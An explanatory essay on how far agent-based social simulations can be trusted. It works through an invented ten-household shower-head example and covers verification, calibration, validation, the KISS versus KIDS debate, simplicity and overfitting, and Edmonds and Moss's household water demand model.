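# How far abstract social simulations can be trusted: simplification, unpredictability and accuracy

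## What a social simulation is and how one is checked

A social simulation is a computer model of many interacting people, households or firms that researchers use to study real societies. Most are agent-based models, in which each actor, or agent, follows its own rules. Gallagher and Bryson (2017), in *Agent-based Modelling*, describe the method as a way to examine large-scale effects that arise from individual actors' behaviour. Klein, Marx and Fischbach, in *Agent-Based Modeling in Social Science, History, and Philosophy. An Introduction*, write that it has become common in the social sciences and some of the humanities.

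If a social simulation ends with an artificial city split into two segregated halves, that result is first a fact about a computer program. To learn about an actual city, someone has to turn knowledge of the model into knowledge of its target, the part of the world the modeller wants to learn about. *Models in Science*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes this as having to "translate" one into the other. This is hard even when the model is a physical copy. Engineers who tow a 1:100 model of a ship through water cannot multiply its drag by a hundred to get the ship's drag, because the relation between the two is nonlinear and complicated enough to need its own study.

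People can also trust a model without good reason. *[In]Credible Models* (2024), a paper on simulations in policy-making, defines a model's credibility as confidence in what one can infer from it, and distinguishes this from whether the model matches its target. Its worst case is a fishery model that people wrongly considered credible. The model overestimated how fast cod reproduce, overfishing followed, and the North Atlantic cod population nearly collapsed.

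Some of the best-known agent-based models in social science are very small. Thomas Schelling published one on residential segregation in 1971. In Robert Axelrod's 1997 model of cultural influence, actors sit on a grid, each has a "culture" of five features, and the more alike two actors are, the more likely they are to interact. Axelrod studied the regions of shared culture that formed.

Bruce Edmonds and Scott Moss, two persistent critics of models this spare, build simulations themselves. Moss founded the Centre for Policy Modelling in Manchester, and Edmonds joined in 1994, partway through a doctorate on the meaning of "complexity". In a CoMSES Net profile, *Bruce Edmonds*, Edmonds recalls that they were doing agent-based social simulation before they knew its name, and that for some years they met nobody else who did it. Moss's quarrel was first with economics. According to an author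 note in JASSS, the *Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation*, he wrote two books meant to show economists how they might do good science, but "failed".

### A street of ten households

In an invented example, ten households live on a street around a pond, so number 10 is next door to number 1. At the start, only numbers 3 and 8 have a water-saving shower head. Each month, every household without one picks one of its two neighbours at random. If that neighbour has the shower head, the household copies it with probability *p*. The households all decide at once, based on who had one at the start of the month.

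The households are the agents, the monthly procedure is their rule, and *p* is a parameter, a number that the modeller can adjust. Here *p* is one-half. In the first month, only households 2, 4, 7 and 9 live beside a household with a shower head. Each has a one-in-two chance of looking at that neighbour and then a one-in-two chance of copying it, so a one-in-four chance overall. In one run of the program, household 4 copies and the other three do not, which makes three shower heads. Households 5 and 9 copy in the second month, bringing the total to five, and household 7 copies in the third, bringing it to six.

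The chance events come from a random-number generator that starts from a number called the seed. Running the model again with the same seed reproduces the same history exactly. With another seed, nobody copies in the first month, number 2 copies in the second, nobody copies in the third, and the street ends with three shower heads instead of six. Four candidates, each with a one-in-four chance of copying, add one shower head a month on average, so the total after three months averages almost exactly five. But about one run in six ends at three or fewer, and about one in three ends at six or more. A single run is therefore weak evidence even about the model, so *Verifying and Validating Simulations* (David, Fachada and Rosa, 2017) recommends several runs with different seeds for each setting.

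### Verification

Verification means checking that the program does what its author intended. Suppose the programmer lets the households decide one after another, from 1 to 10, when the author wanted them to decide at the same time. Household 5 can then copy household 4 just after household 4 has copied household 3, and the fashion can spread along half the street in a month. On average, the households install about 1.14 new shower heads in the first month instead of one.

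This small error is easy to miss. One standard check is to set a parameter to an extreme value. With *p* at zero, nothing should ever change, and the faulty program passes this test. A trace, which follows one variable through the run, can reveal the error, because eventually number 5 acquires a shower head in a month when neither of its neighbours had one at the start.

Whether this counts as a mistake depends on what the author wrote down. If the description said only that households look at their neighbours every month, both programs would fit it. David and colleagues observe that many apparent coding errors are just one of several possible interpretations of a loosely stated idea. They would consider a program verified with reasonable confidence only after someone has replicated it or aligned it with a valid existing model.

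### Calibration and free parameters

Calibration means setting a model's adjustable numbers so that its output matches known data. Say that a survey of a real street, which also began with two shower heads, finds four after three months. The model's average is close to 2 + 6*p*, so the modeller lowers *p* from one-half to one-third and the average falls from five to four. (The faulty program calibrates just as well, at a slightly lower *p*. A model can fail verification and still fit the data.)

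The match is not very impressive. If nobody can measure *p* on the real street, it is a free parameter, and the modeller can bring the average to anything from two to nearly eight by adjusting it, so a fit at four was guaranteed. The survey doesn't determine *p* either, since 30 per cent of runs end at exactly four shower heads with *p* at one-third, and 23 per cent do with *p* at one-half.

Larger models have more such numbers to adjust, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that cheap computing power tempts modellers to add too many, which can improve the fit without improving understanding. Moss (2008), in *Alternative Approaches to the Empirical Validation of Agent-Based Models*, describes a systematic calibration method that economists use. They set plausible ranges for the parameters, run the model across them, keep only the combinations that make the known facts most likely,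 and ask historians to narrow those down further. With only one survey of the ten-household street, this method would leave a wide range of possible values. Moss also cites the modeller Guillaume Deffuant's blunter view that, where results are sensitive to the exact parameters and equations, modellers should choose the ones that give the required result.

The problem is circular, because a modeller can tune *p* only for a given rule and can judge the rule only at some value of *p*. *Model Capacity Frontier* (2026) describes this difficulty for agent-based models in general. A partial solution is to tune the model without the rules being tested. In the procedure of *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026), researchers calibrate a baseline world and hold it fixed before they run any of the candidate rules, so the tuning cannot favour one of them. The baseline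 itself may still be wrong.

### Validation, of the agents and of the whole

Validation means checking a model against evidence about its target. If the simulated street runs for three years at the calibrated value of *p*, all ten households have the shower head by the end of practically every run. If the surveyors return to the real street after three years and find only six shower heads, the model has failed validation, even if its code has no bugs and it fit the early data well.

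David and colleagues list three kinds of evidence: observations made after the model has produced its output, records of the past, and knowledge of how the parts of the target work. They insist that none of it can be weighed without knowing the model's purpose. They also point out that matching past or future data cannot by itself establish the mechanism, the process by which the model or the world produces the outcome.

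Suppose the surveyors return to the street and find that the totals match. They then interview the households and learn that a plumber had gone from door to door offering a discount, and that nobody knew or cared what the neighbours had in their bathrooms. The model has reproduced the real total with agents that do not behave like the people on the street. This would mislead anyone who acted on the model. A water company that relied on it would give away a few shower heads and wait for the neighbours to copy, when it would have done better to hire the plumber.

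A simulation can also produce the wrong pattern even when its agents behave much like real people. Suppose people do copy each other about one time in three, as in the model, but they copy the parents they meet at the school gate rather than the household next door. Shower heads in the model then spread from house to adjoining house, while in the real street they turn up scattered. Who sees what, and in which order, is as much a part of the model as the agents are. *Bias Cascade* (2026), a paper on simulations whose agents run on large language models, cites evidence that scheduling and exposure to information may shape the collective outcome more strongly than anything the agents communicate to each other.

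In *Sociology and simulation*, Edmonds and Moss (2005) say that a modeller "microvalidates" a model against accounts of individual behaviour and "macrovalidates" it against aggregate data. They see the ability to do both to the same model as the great attraction of agent-based models. Matching the aggregate data does not show that the individual-level mechanisms are valid, as *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) also stresses. Robert Axtell and Joshua Epstein made a similar distinction in a 1994 scale, which the blog post *Epstein's levels for agent based models performance* reproduces. At level 0 the model is a caricature. At level 1 it resembles the large-scale pattern qualitatively, at level 2 it matches that pattern quantitatively, and at level 3 it matches data on individuals quantitatively. The calibrated street reaches level 2 for a single survey figure.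 To reach level 3, it would have to match data on which kinds of household acquired a shower head, and when.

Checking the agents is laborious, and researchers disagree about what evidence to use. In *Towards Good Social Science*, Moss and Edmonds (2005) want software agents to describe accurately how real individuals behave and interact, and they give people's accounts of themselves priority over theory. They complain that economists dismiss such accounts as anecdotal, but concede that people do not always understand their own reasons and that a modeller can rarely talk to everyone involved. A self-report is weak evidence of a motive, though it would have been enough to expose the plumber.

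In practice, many modellers do little validation of either kind. *[In]Credible Models* reports that reviews of models built during the COVID-19 pandemic found low levels of documentation and validation. Another review, of agent-based models in policy-making since 2000, found the same weakness and no mention of a public administration formally assessing a model's quality before using it.

### Abstraction, simplification and idealisation

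The ten-household street is obviously unlike any real street, but it is unlike one in several ways that call for different defences.

Abstraction means describing things at a general level, such as referring to "households" and "shower heads" without specifying family size or brand. The description is true but lacks detail. Simplification means leaving out something the modeller knows is there and believes affects people, such as the price of water. Idealisation means assuming something the modeller knows to be false, such as that every household knows exactly what is in its neighbour's bathroom.

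Sánchez-Dorado (2025), in *Abstraction as Strategy for Worldmaking*, reports that philosophers of science commonly define abstraction as the omission of irrelevant features. She criticises this definition, partly because the parts of a system depend on one another, so omitting one often distorts the rest. In the street example, suppose the water company raised its prices in the second month. The model contains no prices, so calibration attributes the effect of the price rise to *p*. Leaving out prices therefore makes the model overstate how much neighbours influence each other.

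Idealisations are deliberate. Mäki (2019), in *Puzzled by idealizations and understanding their functions*, calls them "strategic falsehoods" and distinguishes them from errors, lies and untested hypotheses. Mäki would also reserve the word for assumptions of some perfection or extreme, such as zero friction or complete information. Since the modeller already knows that an idealisation is false, its falsity is no objection to it. A critic can fairly ask which true claim the modeller means to make with it.

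Mäki distinguishes four such claims, and a modeller who assumes all-knowing households could be making any of them. The modeller may mean that people's ignorance of their neighbours' bathrooms makes a negligible difference to the total, or that the model applies only to streets where neighbours do know. The modeller may mean only that the assumption keeps the model tractable, which is no evidence about streets. Finally, the modeller may mean that the assumption is an early step, which a later version will relax. A survey could test the first claim, but the last is a promise that nobody can check until the later version exists. The modelling advice known as KISS ("Keep It Simple, Stupid"), to start from the simplest model and add detail only when forced to, relies heavily on that promise. Edmonds and Moss responded with KIDS ("Keep It Descriptive, Stupid"), which starts from all the available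 evidence and removes detail only when the model and the evidence justify it.

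## Edmonds and Moss's argument against starting from a simple model

KISS began as an army slogan, and the best-known case for it in social simulation comes from the political scientist Robert Axelrod. In *The Complexity of Cooperation* (1997), Axelrod describes agent-based modelling as a way of doing thought experiments. The aim is to improve people's intuition about processes that may occur in many settings, not to represent any one setting accurately. Because people can only follow so much, the model should be simple enough that when it produces a surprise, the researcher and the audience can be confident they understand everything that went into it. They can find the rule responsible if the program has three rules, but if it has three hundred, they may not be able to tell a discovery from a bug. Axelrod therefore wants a model's complexity to be in its results, not its assumptions.

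Axelrod's own favourite model is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate. Each does better by refusing, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both refuse than if both cooperate. When the same pair plays repeatedly, a player can use a strategy called tit for tat: cooperate first, then copy whatever the other player did last time. Axelrod studied the game with the Cold War in mind. Later, experiments showed stickleback fish using tit for tat, and a colleague told Axelrod that it had won her a better divorce settlement. As Axelrod says, a model that helps with both fish and divorces cannot owe its usefulness to accuracy about either. (It took separate experiments to find out what the fish do, though. The game supplied the idea to test.)

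Axelrod also gives exceptions to KISS, which people who quote the slogan often leave out. A simulation that forecasts interest rates three months ahead or trains the crew of a supertanker needs to be as accurate as possible, and may need complicated assumptions.

### The case for KIDS

In 2004, Edmonds and Moss proposed KIDS, an approach in which the modeller starts with whatever model relates most directly to the target, drawing on the widest possible range of evidence, including anecdotes and expert opinion. Their example was a simulation of household water demand.

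Edmonds and Moss argue that nothing guarantees that a social phenomenon has an adequate simple model. A modeller who leaves something out at the start usually never learns whether it mattered, and adding pieces to a simple model that fails tends to produce another model much like it. Modellers once had to accept these problems because they couldn't solve anything more complicated, but computers have removed that limit. Edmonds and Moss conclude that modellers should begin with the evidence and remove a detail only when they have a reason to.

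*From Agent Simulation to Social Simulator* (2025), a review of the field, explains that supporters of KIDS regard simplification as a possible result of analysis rather than a starting point. The simplified version must still agree with the evidence and explain the phenomenon as well as the detailed one did. A modeller who follows KIDS could end up with three rules and would know that the other details made no difference, which a modeller who started with three rules would not know.

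### Whether an adequate simple model exists

Edmonds (2023), in *The inevitable “layering” of models to extend the reach of our understanding*, accepts that there is a trade-off between simplicity and adequacy, but calls it an incredibly strong assumption that an adequate simple model always exists. Modellers often assume that there is a "sweet spot" where a model is just simple enough to handle and still good enough to be informative. Success in physics has led people to expect this, but social scientists have no comparable record of success.

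A defender of KISS can answer that nothing guarantees complicated causes either. A complicated pattern is no evidence of complicated rules if simple rules can also produce it. Schelling's segregated cities look complicated, but they come from households following a very short rule. *Advancing the Art of Simulation in the Social Sciences* (Axelrod 2005) presents simulation as a tool for finding the surprising consequences of simple assumptions.

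That seems right, and it means that neither side knows in advance how much detail a model of a given phenomenon needs. Moss and Edmonds picture abstract theory as a thin pinnacle on a broad base of concrete description, and they argue that scientists cannot know which details in the base were important until they have reached the pinnacle. Newton's laws, for example, are sparse, but people found them after generations of careful measurement.

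Even if one accepts this argument, a more detailed model may be less general. The population biologist Richard Levins argued in 1966 that modellers cannot maximise generality, realism and precision together, and must give up some of one to gain more of the other two. *Spatial interactions in agent-based modeling* (2014) cites a similar claim that theories of social behaviour cannot be general, accurate and simple all at once. A KIDS model of one valley's water use is more realistic about that valley, but may not apply to the next. Tit for tat, by contrast, could be applied to fish as well as diplomats because it contained nothing specific to diplomats.

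Levins's claim is a generalisation about modelling practice, not a theorem, since a badly built model can improve in all three respects at once. But the claim describes what KIDS usually gives up, and Levins had a use for simple models that KIDS has trouble matching. If several simple models make different false assumptions and still agree on a result, the result probably doesn't depend on any one of those assumptions. This works only when the models differ in the assumptions that might be producing the result. Five models of the ten-household street could use five different copying rules and all omit the plumber, in which case their agreement wouldn't show whether leaving out the plumber affects the result.

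In *Levins and the Lure of Artificial Worlds*, Bullock starts from Levins's work and asks why some modellers treat a simulation as an artificial world where they can run experiments and collect data about the real one. A model full of realistic detail probably makes this more tempting than a bare grid does, which is a risk for KIDS.

### What an early omission hides

A modeller can't find out whether the price of water matters by running a model that has no prices in it. Under KISS, the modeller compares the simple model with data and adds prices if the fit is poor. But the model may fit adequately without prices even when they matter. On the ten-household street, the copying probability made up for the missing price rise, so the modeller would not have had to add prices.

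A modeller who adds details to a simple model one at a time can miss those that work only in combination, even though a comparison between a model with prices and one without is the same whether the prices are added or removed. Suppose, in another invented case, that households buy a shower head only when they have two reasons to. The modeller starts with neither reason in the model and adds recommendations from neighbours, but nobody buys because every household has at most one reason. The modeller then replaces the recommendations with a plumber's discount, and again nobody buys, so both details look useless. A second modeller, who has interviewed people who mentioned both, starts with both and finds that purchases stop when either one is removed. Statisticians meet the same problem when they choose variables for a regression one at a time.

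Starting from evidence, as KIDS does, reduces the number of untested omissions but can't eliminate them. Twenty details that can each be included or left out make 1,048,576 possible models, and each needs many runs, so no one tests them all. A KIDS modeller who removes one detail at a time will leave most combinations untried. The model will also lack any factor that no interviewee mentioned, just as it would if the modeller had cut that factor for simplicity.

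The claim that elaborated models stay close to their starting point is about how people behave. In the abstract of *Simplicity is not truth-indicative* (2002), Edmonds says that humans are known to elaborate unsuccessful theories rather than revise them thoroughly. This could easily happen in the street example, where the model put a shower head in all ten households but the surveyors found only six. The quickest repair is to make some households stubborn and adjust their share until the model fits, but this still leaves a model of neighbours copying each other, with no plumber in it.

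Axelrod's career is a partial counterexample. In 1995 the United Nations invited him to a conference with people from all the warring factions in the former Yugoslavia, who wanted to know how a game with two equal players applied to a conflict with some fifteen sides and very unequal power. Axelrod had already been working on such questions, and *The Complexity of Cooperation* contains models with unequal power, with many sides and with players who misunderstand each other. The book's model of cultural influence doesn't use the Prisoner's Dilemma. So a modeller can start with a simple model, see its limits and start again with a different one. But KISS is only a rule for when to add detail to a model, and gives no guidance on when to abandon it.

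### What computing power changed

Economists used to keep their models simple because they had to solve the equations. Pyka and Werker (2009), in *The Methodology of Simulation Models*, agree with Edmonds and Moss that simulation has removed this reason, so modellers can now choose how simple a model should be based on its subject matter. They do not conclude that models should become enormous, since a 1:1 map showing every tree and every bump in the road would help a driver going from Hohenheim to Delft no more than looking out of the window.

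The point about computers weakens the economists' old reason for simplicity but hardly affects Axelrod's. Axelrod was already using simulation because nobody could deduce what a population of adaptive agents would do. He wanted models simple enough for people to understand, and faster processors haven't made people able to understand more complex ones. A detailed model can reproduce a phenomenon and still leave its author to explain both the model and the phenomenon.

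Modellers are expected to understand their own models completely, and Edmonds asks what they should do when every adequate model of a phenomenon is too complex for that. The answer, which gives the essay its title, is to layer the models, using a simpler model to help people understand the complicated one. The simpler model's target is then the complicated model, and someone has to check how well the two agree. This is easier than checking a model against a society, because a modeller can rerun a program a thousand times with one rule changed and look inside every agent while it runs. Someone still has to check the complicated model against the real target, and layering doesn't make that easier.

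### Evidence before theory

Starting from evidence is good advice only if evidence deserves more trust than the theory it displaces. Moss and Edmonds argue that it does in the natural sciences, because when theory and evidence conflict, the theory eventually changes. Kepler worked out the laws of planetary motion from Tycho Brahe's measurements. Michael Faraday spent years showing that electricity from magnets, friction and chemicals had the same effects. Charles Darwin spent years studying barnacles before publishing on evolution.

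Moss and Edmonds contrast this with a paper they picked at random from the theoretical articles in a recent issue of *The Economic Journal*. It analyses a race for patents in which the current patent holder can commit to a level of research spending. The paper extends earlier theory, uses no direct observation of innovating firms, and cites one statistical study as empirical support. Moss and Edmonds call this good scientists doing bad science. One article is a small sample, and a theoretical article should be expected to focus on theory. Their complaint is more convincing as a criticism of economics as a discipline. Physicists can rely on theory in a new case because others have tested it thoroughly in favourable ones, whereas, they say, nobody has ever observed an economy that satisfies the strong equilibrium conditions of economic theory.

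Some of the history that Edmonds and Moss cite supports KISS. They acknowledge that Copernicus's sun-centred system was at first much less accurate than the old earth-centred one, unless he made it just as complicated. It was attractive because it easily explained why planets sometimes appear to move backwards. A defender of KISS could cite this as a strong precedent, since a fairly simple model that was wrong in its details still explained something and was worth keeping until better data supported it.

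Moss and Edmonds conclude that untested theory must not constrain the design of simulated agents. If people describe their reasons in words that the modeller's mathematics can't represent, the modeller should drop the mathematics. However, evidence is never free of theory. Researchers choose whom to interview and what to ask, and the people they interview have theories of their own. Moss and Edmonds give the example of guests who all leave a party early because of open hostility between the hosts. Anyone there would report that as a fact, but it is already an explanation, and it may be mistaken.

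They concede in a footnote that modellers cannot avoid all prior untested theory, and ask them to stay flexible about it. This is weaker than the slogan, and more defensible. It tells a modeller what to do in a conflict. If the theory says that households weigh costs and benefits, and the households say that they bought whatever the plumber had in the van, the theory should give way until someone finds better evidence. There is some support for letting theory steer less at the collecting stage too. The Santa Fe Institute reports a computer simulation by the cognitive scientist Marina Dubova in which random experiments led to better models than experiments that scientists chose on the basis of earlier assumptions. (It is itself an abstract simulation, of scientists.)

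### Whether simplicity is a sign of truth

In *Simplicity is not truth-indicative*, Edmonds argues that where the evidence supports two theories equally, the simpler one is neither more likely to be true nor likely to be nearer the truth. This contradicts a defence of KISS that many people would give, though Axelrod didn't. They would say that simpler theories are more likely to be true, so a modeller who starts with a simple model starts near the truth.

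*Simplicity*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, separates two versions of Occam's razor, the principle that favours simpler theories. In the epistemic version, it is rational to *believe* the simpler of two theories, other things being equal. In the methodological version, it is rational to *work with* the simpler one. Edmonds attacks only the epistemic version and accepts that simple theories have obvious practical advantages. Axelrod's argument from limited understanding is methodological, so Axelrod could be right to start with a simple model even if Edmonds is entirely right about the epistemic version.

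The word "simple" is also ambiguous. The same entry distinguishes a theory with few principles from a theory that posits few things, and the two can conflict. Astronomers who posited an unseen planet, Neptune, could explain the odd orbits of its neighbours without complicating the laws of motion. On the ten-household street, adding a plumber gives the model one more actor but might let the modeller delete three special rules about stubborn households, and KISS gives no basis for deciding which version is simpler.

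An indicator should respond to what it indicates. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is sometimes right, but nobody can learn the temperature from it. Kevin Kelly, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, raises this problem for the razor, which favours simple theories whatever the world is like. In *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation* (2005), he asks how a fixed bias towards simplicity could help anyone find a truth that may be complex, and finds the textbook answers "wishful, circular, or irrelevant". *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) reports no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true.

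Edmonds also has to explain why scientists like simple theories so much if simplicity is no guide to truth. One explanation is that people tend to elaborate theories that have failed, so a theory's complexity is often a symptom of past failure. Critics have objected that this requires separating a theory's core from its patches, which no one can do by looking at the finished theory. They are right about the finished theory, but a simulation has a version history, which can show what the modeller added and after which disappointing results. If Edmonds's explanation is correct, it is awkward for KISS, because the complexity to distrust is the kind that builds up when a modeller starts simple and adds things under pressure. That reason for distrust doesn't apply to a model that was detailed from the beginning because the evidence was detailed.

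The other explanation is that a fixed data set can justify adjusting only a limited number of parameters. This problem, called overfitting, is also the most serious technical objection to KIDS.

### Overfitting and the Akaike criterion

A model overfits when its adjustable numbers are set to match chance features of one set of data. Suppose that two more households on a long street acquire a shower head every month, so that the true totals over five months are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. A surveyor makes some mistakes and counts 3, 3, 6, 9 and 10. The best straight line through these counts has two adjustable numbers. It misses all five points, but predicts 12.2 for the sixth month and 14.2 for the seventh, close to the true figures of 12 and 14. A curve with five adjustable numbers can pass through all five points exactly, but it predicts a fall to 8 in the sixth month and 3 in the seventh.

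The Akaike information criterion, or AIC, puts a price on adjustable numbers so that modellers can compare models of different sizes. The formula is

AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*

where *k* is the number of parameters that the modeller fits to the data, and *L* is the likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the observed data once the modeller has chosen the best values for those parameters. A lower AIC is better. Take a model with *k* = 3 and ln *L* = −100. Its AIC is 6 + 200 = 206. A larger model with *k* = 10 fits better, with ln *L* = −96, which means that it makes the observed data about 55 times more probable. But its AIC is 20 + 192 = 212, so the criterion prefers the smaller model. The larger one would have needed a ln *L* above −93 to win.

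With a large sample and a well-behaved model, tuning a parameter raises ln *L* on the data in hand by about half a unit on average, even if the parameter corresponds to nothing real. It also lowers ln *L* on new data by about half a unit, because the tuned value has followed noise. The fit therefore overstates how well the model will do on new data by about one unit per parameter, which is why the penalty is one unit each. Subtracting it gives −103 for the smaller model and −106 for the larger, and AIC is these figures multiplied by −2. If the smaller model is a special case of the larger one, seven useless parameters would raise ln *L* by 3.5 on average, so the larger model's gain of 4 is hardly more than would be expected by chance.

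None of this makes the smaller model more likely to be true. Suppose the seven extra parameters stand for real but weak influences, and including them improves ln *L* by a genuine 0.005 per observation. With 100 observations, the genuine gain is 0.5 and chance adds 3.5, for a total of 4 on average, as in the example, so AIC selects the smaller model. With 1,000 observations, the genuine gain is 5 and the total is 8.5, which exceeds the penalty of 7, so AIC selects the larger one. AIC's choice changes only because the modeller has more data with which to estimate the same influences.

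An even simpler reason to keep the two questions apart is that a model can predict worse than another without being less probable. If the smaller model is the larger one with seven parameters set to zero, the larger model is true whenever the smaller one is. It therefore cannot be less probable, however badly it predicts after being fitted to 100 observations. Kelly (2007), in *A New Solution to the Puzzle of Simplicity*, likewise treats arguments from overfitting as arguments about accurate prediction, which do not explain how simplicity would help in finding the true theory.

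This weakens the case for KIDS less than people sometimes suppose, because *k* counts only the numbers that the modeller fits. Copying the size of each household from a census adds detail but no free parameters. If the modeller instead invents a "sensitivity to neighbours" for each household and tunes them all, the model gains one free parameter per household and will overfit badly. KIDS recommends the census kind of detail, but interviews rarely give exact numbers, so the modeller has to fill the gaps somehow. Someone who tries fifty versions of the copying rule and keeps the best is also fitting the model to the data, even though *k* stays the same. For many agent-based models no one can calculate *L*, so modellers often have to weigh fit against the number of parameters by judgement.

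### Other defences of simple theories

Some defenders of Occam's razor think that simplicity must be evidence of truth on purely mathematical grounds. There are infinitely many hypotheses that anyone could write down, and if no two of them can be true together, their probabilities can't add up to more than one. So at most ten can have a probability of a tenth or more, at most a hundred can have a hundredth or more, and so on. Since only finitely many hypotheses have any given length, their probability has to shrink towards zero as they get longer. Critics of Edmonds's essay have used this argument against it.

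The arithmetic is correct, but it is little help in choosing between two particular models. Somebody could give zero probability to every hypothesis under a thousand words long and still satisfy it. The length of a hypothesis also depends on the language. In a language with a single word for "a plumber came round with a discount", that explanation is as short as any. The argument also needs hypotheses that exclude one another, and a small model does not exclude a larger model that contains it.

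A better argument is that simple theories often make narrower predictions, which gain more support when they turn out to be right. Suppose that one model of the street predicts a total of 4, 5 or 6, with equal probability, and a more flexible one gives equal probability to each whole number from 2 to 10. The survey finds 5. The first model gave that result a probability of one-third and the second gave it one-ninth, so the evidence favours the first by three to one and is a reason to believe it more than before. But this support comes from the narrow prediction, and a highly detailed model with the same prediction would have gained just as much.

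Edmonds looked for evidence in machine learning too, and cites a 1995 study that used artificial data with a known right answer. A bias towards simple hypotheses helped when the answer was simple, and a bias towards complex ones helped when it was complex. One critic replied that in the experiments Edmonds cites, many more of the complex hypotheses had high error rates, even in cases where a few of them did best. That is a good reason not to pick a complicated model at random. Edmonds and Moss want modellers to pick the complications from evidence, so the reply touches them only where the evidence is poor. (It often is.)

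Two remaining defences of starting with a simple model do not assume that the world is simple. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, examines one from the mathematics of machine learning. When a researcher chooses from a restricted class of hypotheses, performance on the sample is a more reliable guide to performance on new cases. The researcher can therefore be confident of finding a hypothesis close to the best in the class, but it will still be poor if the class contains no good ones.

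Kelly offers the other, which comes close to a proof that KISS is good practice. Suppose that researchers want to know how many separate influences act on households, and that each influence shows up in the data sooner or later. One researcher says "one" until a second influence appears, then "two", and so on. Another sees one influence and guesses "three". If no more appear for a long time, this researcher has to go back to "one", and may then have to raise the number again as the others turn up. Kelly proves that always choosing the simplest theory compatible with experience, and keeping it as long as it remains the simplest, is necessary and sufficient for minimizing certain worst-case quantities on the way to the truth, including the number of false answers and the number of reversals. This holds even if the simple answer is no more likely than the alternatives at any stage.

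This defence works only if the data eventually force the researcher to correct early omissions, and Edmonds and Moss worry that in social simulation they often don't. If adjusting a copying probability can reproduce the plumber's effect on the totals, no survey of totals will ever lead the modeller to say "two". Kelly's result supports starting simple where omissions show up in the data, as they may in a field with plentiful and varied data, but gives much less support where a modeller has one short series of totals and a few free parameters.

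Philosophers have anticipated this kind of answer. Elliott Sober, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that a preference for simplicity always rests on assumptions about the subject, and that the reasons for it in one field may have nothing to do with the reasons for it in another. Dubova, who led a 2025 reassessment of parsimony, holds a similar view. According to the Santa Fe Institute, Dubova says that the usual justifications of parsimony have not held up over time and that relying on it alone can mislead researchers. Rather than making either parsimony or complexity the default, Dubova treats them as "complementary tools" and says scientists have to judge from the evidence and the context which one their research needs.

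### Matching the approach to the purpose

Social simulators have moved towards the same position. Pyka and Werker call the supposed conflict between KISS and KIDS a misunderstanding left over from when economists had to keep models solvable. They recommend KISS for understanding the core of a problem and KIDS for advising firms and governments, because empirical data are hard to incorporate into very simple models. They also describe a model that uses both approaches. It begins with two regions that share markets for labour and investment goods, and its developers extend it step by step, setting the parameters from data, until they can use it for policy experiments. *From Agent Simulation to Social Simulator* finds that KIDS already shapes current practice, with modellers increasingly taking their agents' starting characteristics, networks and rules of behaviour from real data.

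Edmonds also came to see the dispute as partly a confusion about what models are for. In later work with other modellers, Edmonds distinguished seven purposes, including prediction and illustration, and argued that the choice between KISS and KIDS depends on the modeller's purpose. Axelrod made a similar point in 1997 about interest rates and supertankers. Someone who wants to show how a fashion could spread between neighbours can build the ten-household street in an afternoon and should keep it that simple, but a water company deciding whether to hire plumbers needs a model whose author began by talking to the households.

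## Two models built from evidence: household water use and voting

Edmonds and Moss applied their approach in a model of household water demand, which they described in the *American Journal of Sociology* in 2005. The model concerns how households influence each other's water use, particularly in a drought, when the authorities ask everyone to use less.

The agents are households on a grid. Each household can see what its neighbours do and pays most attention to those most like itself. Another agent represents the water authority, which urges people to save water during a drought. In each one-month step, the households decide how much water to use based on their habits, their neighbours' behaviour and any appeal from the authority, and the program adds up their use.

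In many of the runs, about 55 per cent of households were inclined to copy a neighbour and about 15 per cent to listen to the water company. The runs had either 40 or 100 households, so in the smaller ones only about six households were inclined to listen to the company, and its appeals had to reach most of the others through those six.

### What the experts rejected

The model went through five versions, and experts on water demand judged the results of successive versions. In one, consumption rebounded as soon as a drought ended, which the experts did not accept as realistic. In another, power showers spread within months, whereas real ownership was still below 45 per cent after a decade.

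In both cases, the model got the speed of a change wrong, which a modeller who looked only at average consumption could have missed. The objection about showers is stronger because anyone can look up how many homes have one, while the objection about the rebound relied more on the experts' sense of how people behave after a drought. Still, the experts rejected the model's results at least twice, which shows that asking them can be a real test.

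### Twelve histories and a shuffled neighbourhood

Edmonds and Moss ran the model 12 times under identical conditions, and the 12 histories diverged. Even a perfect model of this kind would produce many possible histories, only one of which happened in the real region, so a run should not be expected to match the real record month by month.

The small number of households makes the ups and downs harder to interpret. If households acted independently, random swings as a share of the total would shrink with the square root of the number of households, so they would be a hundred times smaller in a region of a million households than in a model of 100. Mutual influence can keep the swings large even in a big population. But runs with 40 and 100 households are a weak test of how much of the volatility would remain in a real region, because even independent noise would shrink by only a little over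 a third between those two sizes.

A more informative experiment shuffled the neighbours, which broke up the pattern of who influenced whom. The collective response to drought disappeared, even though the authority was still making its appeals. In this model, then, the appeals alone were not enough to produce the response, which also depended on which households were watching which. A statistical model that treats each household as a separate case would leave out this pattern of influence. The experiment can't show that real neighbourhoods work the same way, and it can't be repeated on real households to find out.

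### Cross-validation

Edmonds and Moss check the model in two ways, which together they call cross-validation. (Statisticians use the word to mean fitting a model to one part of the data and testing it on the rest.) Experts judge whether the simulated households behave believably, and statistical comparisons show whether the totals resemble real ones. Since the exact history differs in every run, these comparisons cover the general character of the series, such as whether large changes come in bursts separated by quiet periods.

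Each check can catch errors that the other misses, so a model that passes both has been tested more thoroughly than a model that passes only one. On the ten-household street, for example, the totals did not reveal the plumber.

A model of household water use can match both expert opinion and the observed totals and still be wrong, if its errors are consistent with both. Suppose the experts wrongly believe that neighbours copy each other, and the modeller writes this into the program. The experts find the simulated households believable, and the totals come out in bursts, but many other mechanisms would also produce bursts. An expert on water demand may not know about some of them, such as the influence of a plumber.

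The experts also helped to build the model they judged. Their approval of the final version came after several rounds of criticism and correction, so it is a bit like a good fit to the data used for calibration. It shows that the modellers responded to the experts' criticism. A stronger test would have been to show the model to a new group of experts, preferably alongside some rival versions, without telling them which one the modellers preferred.

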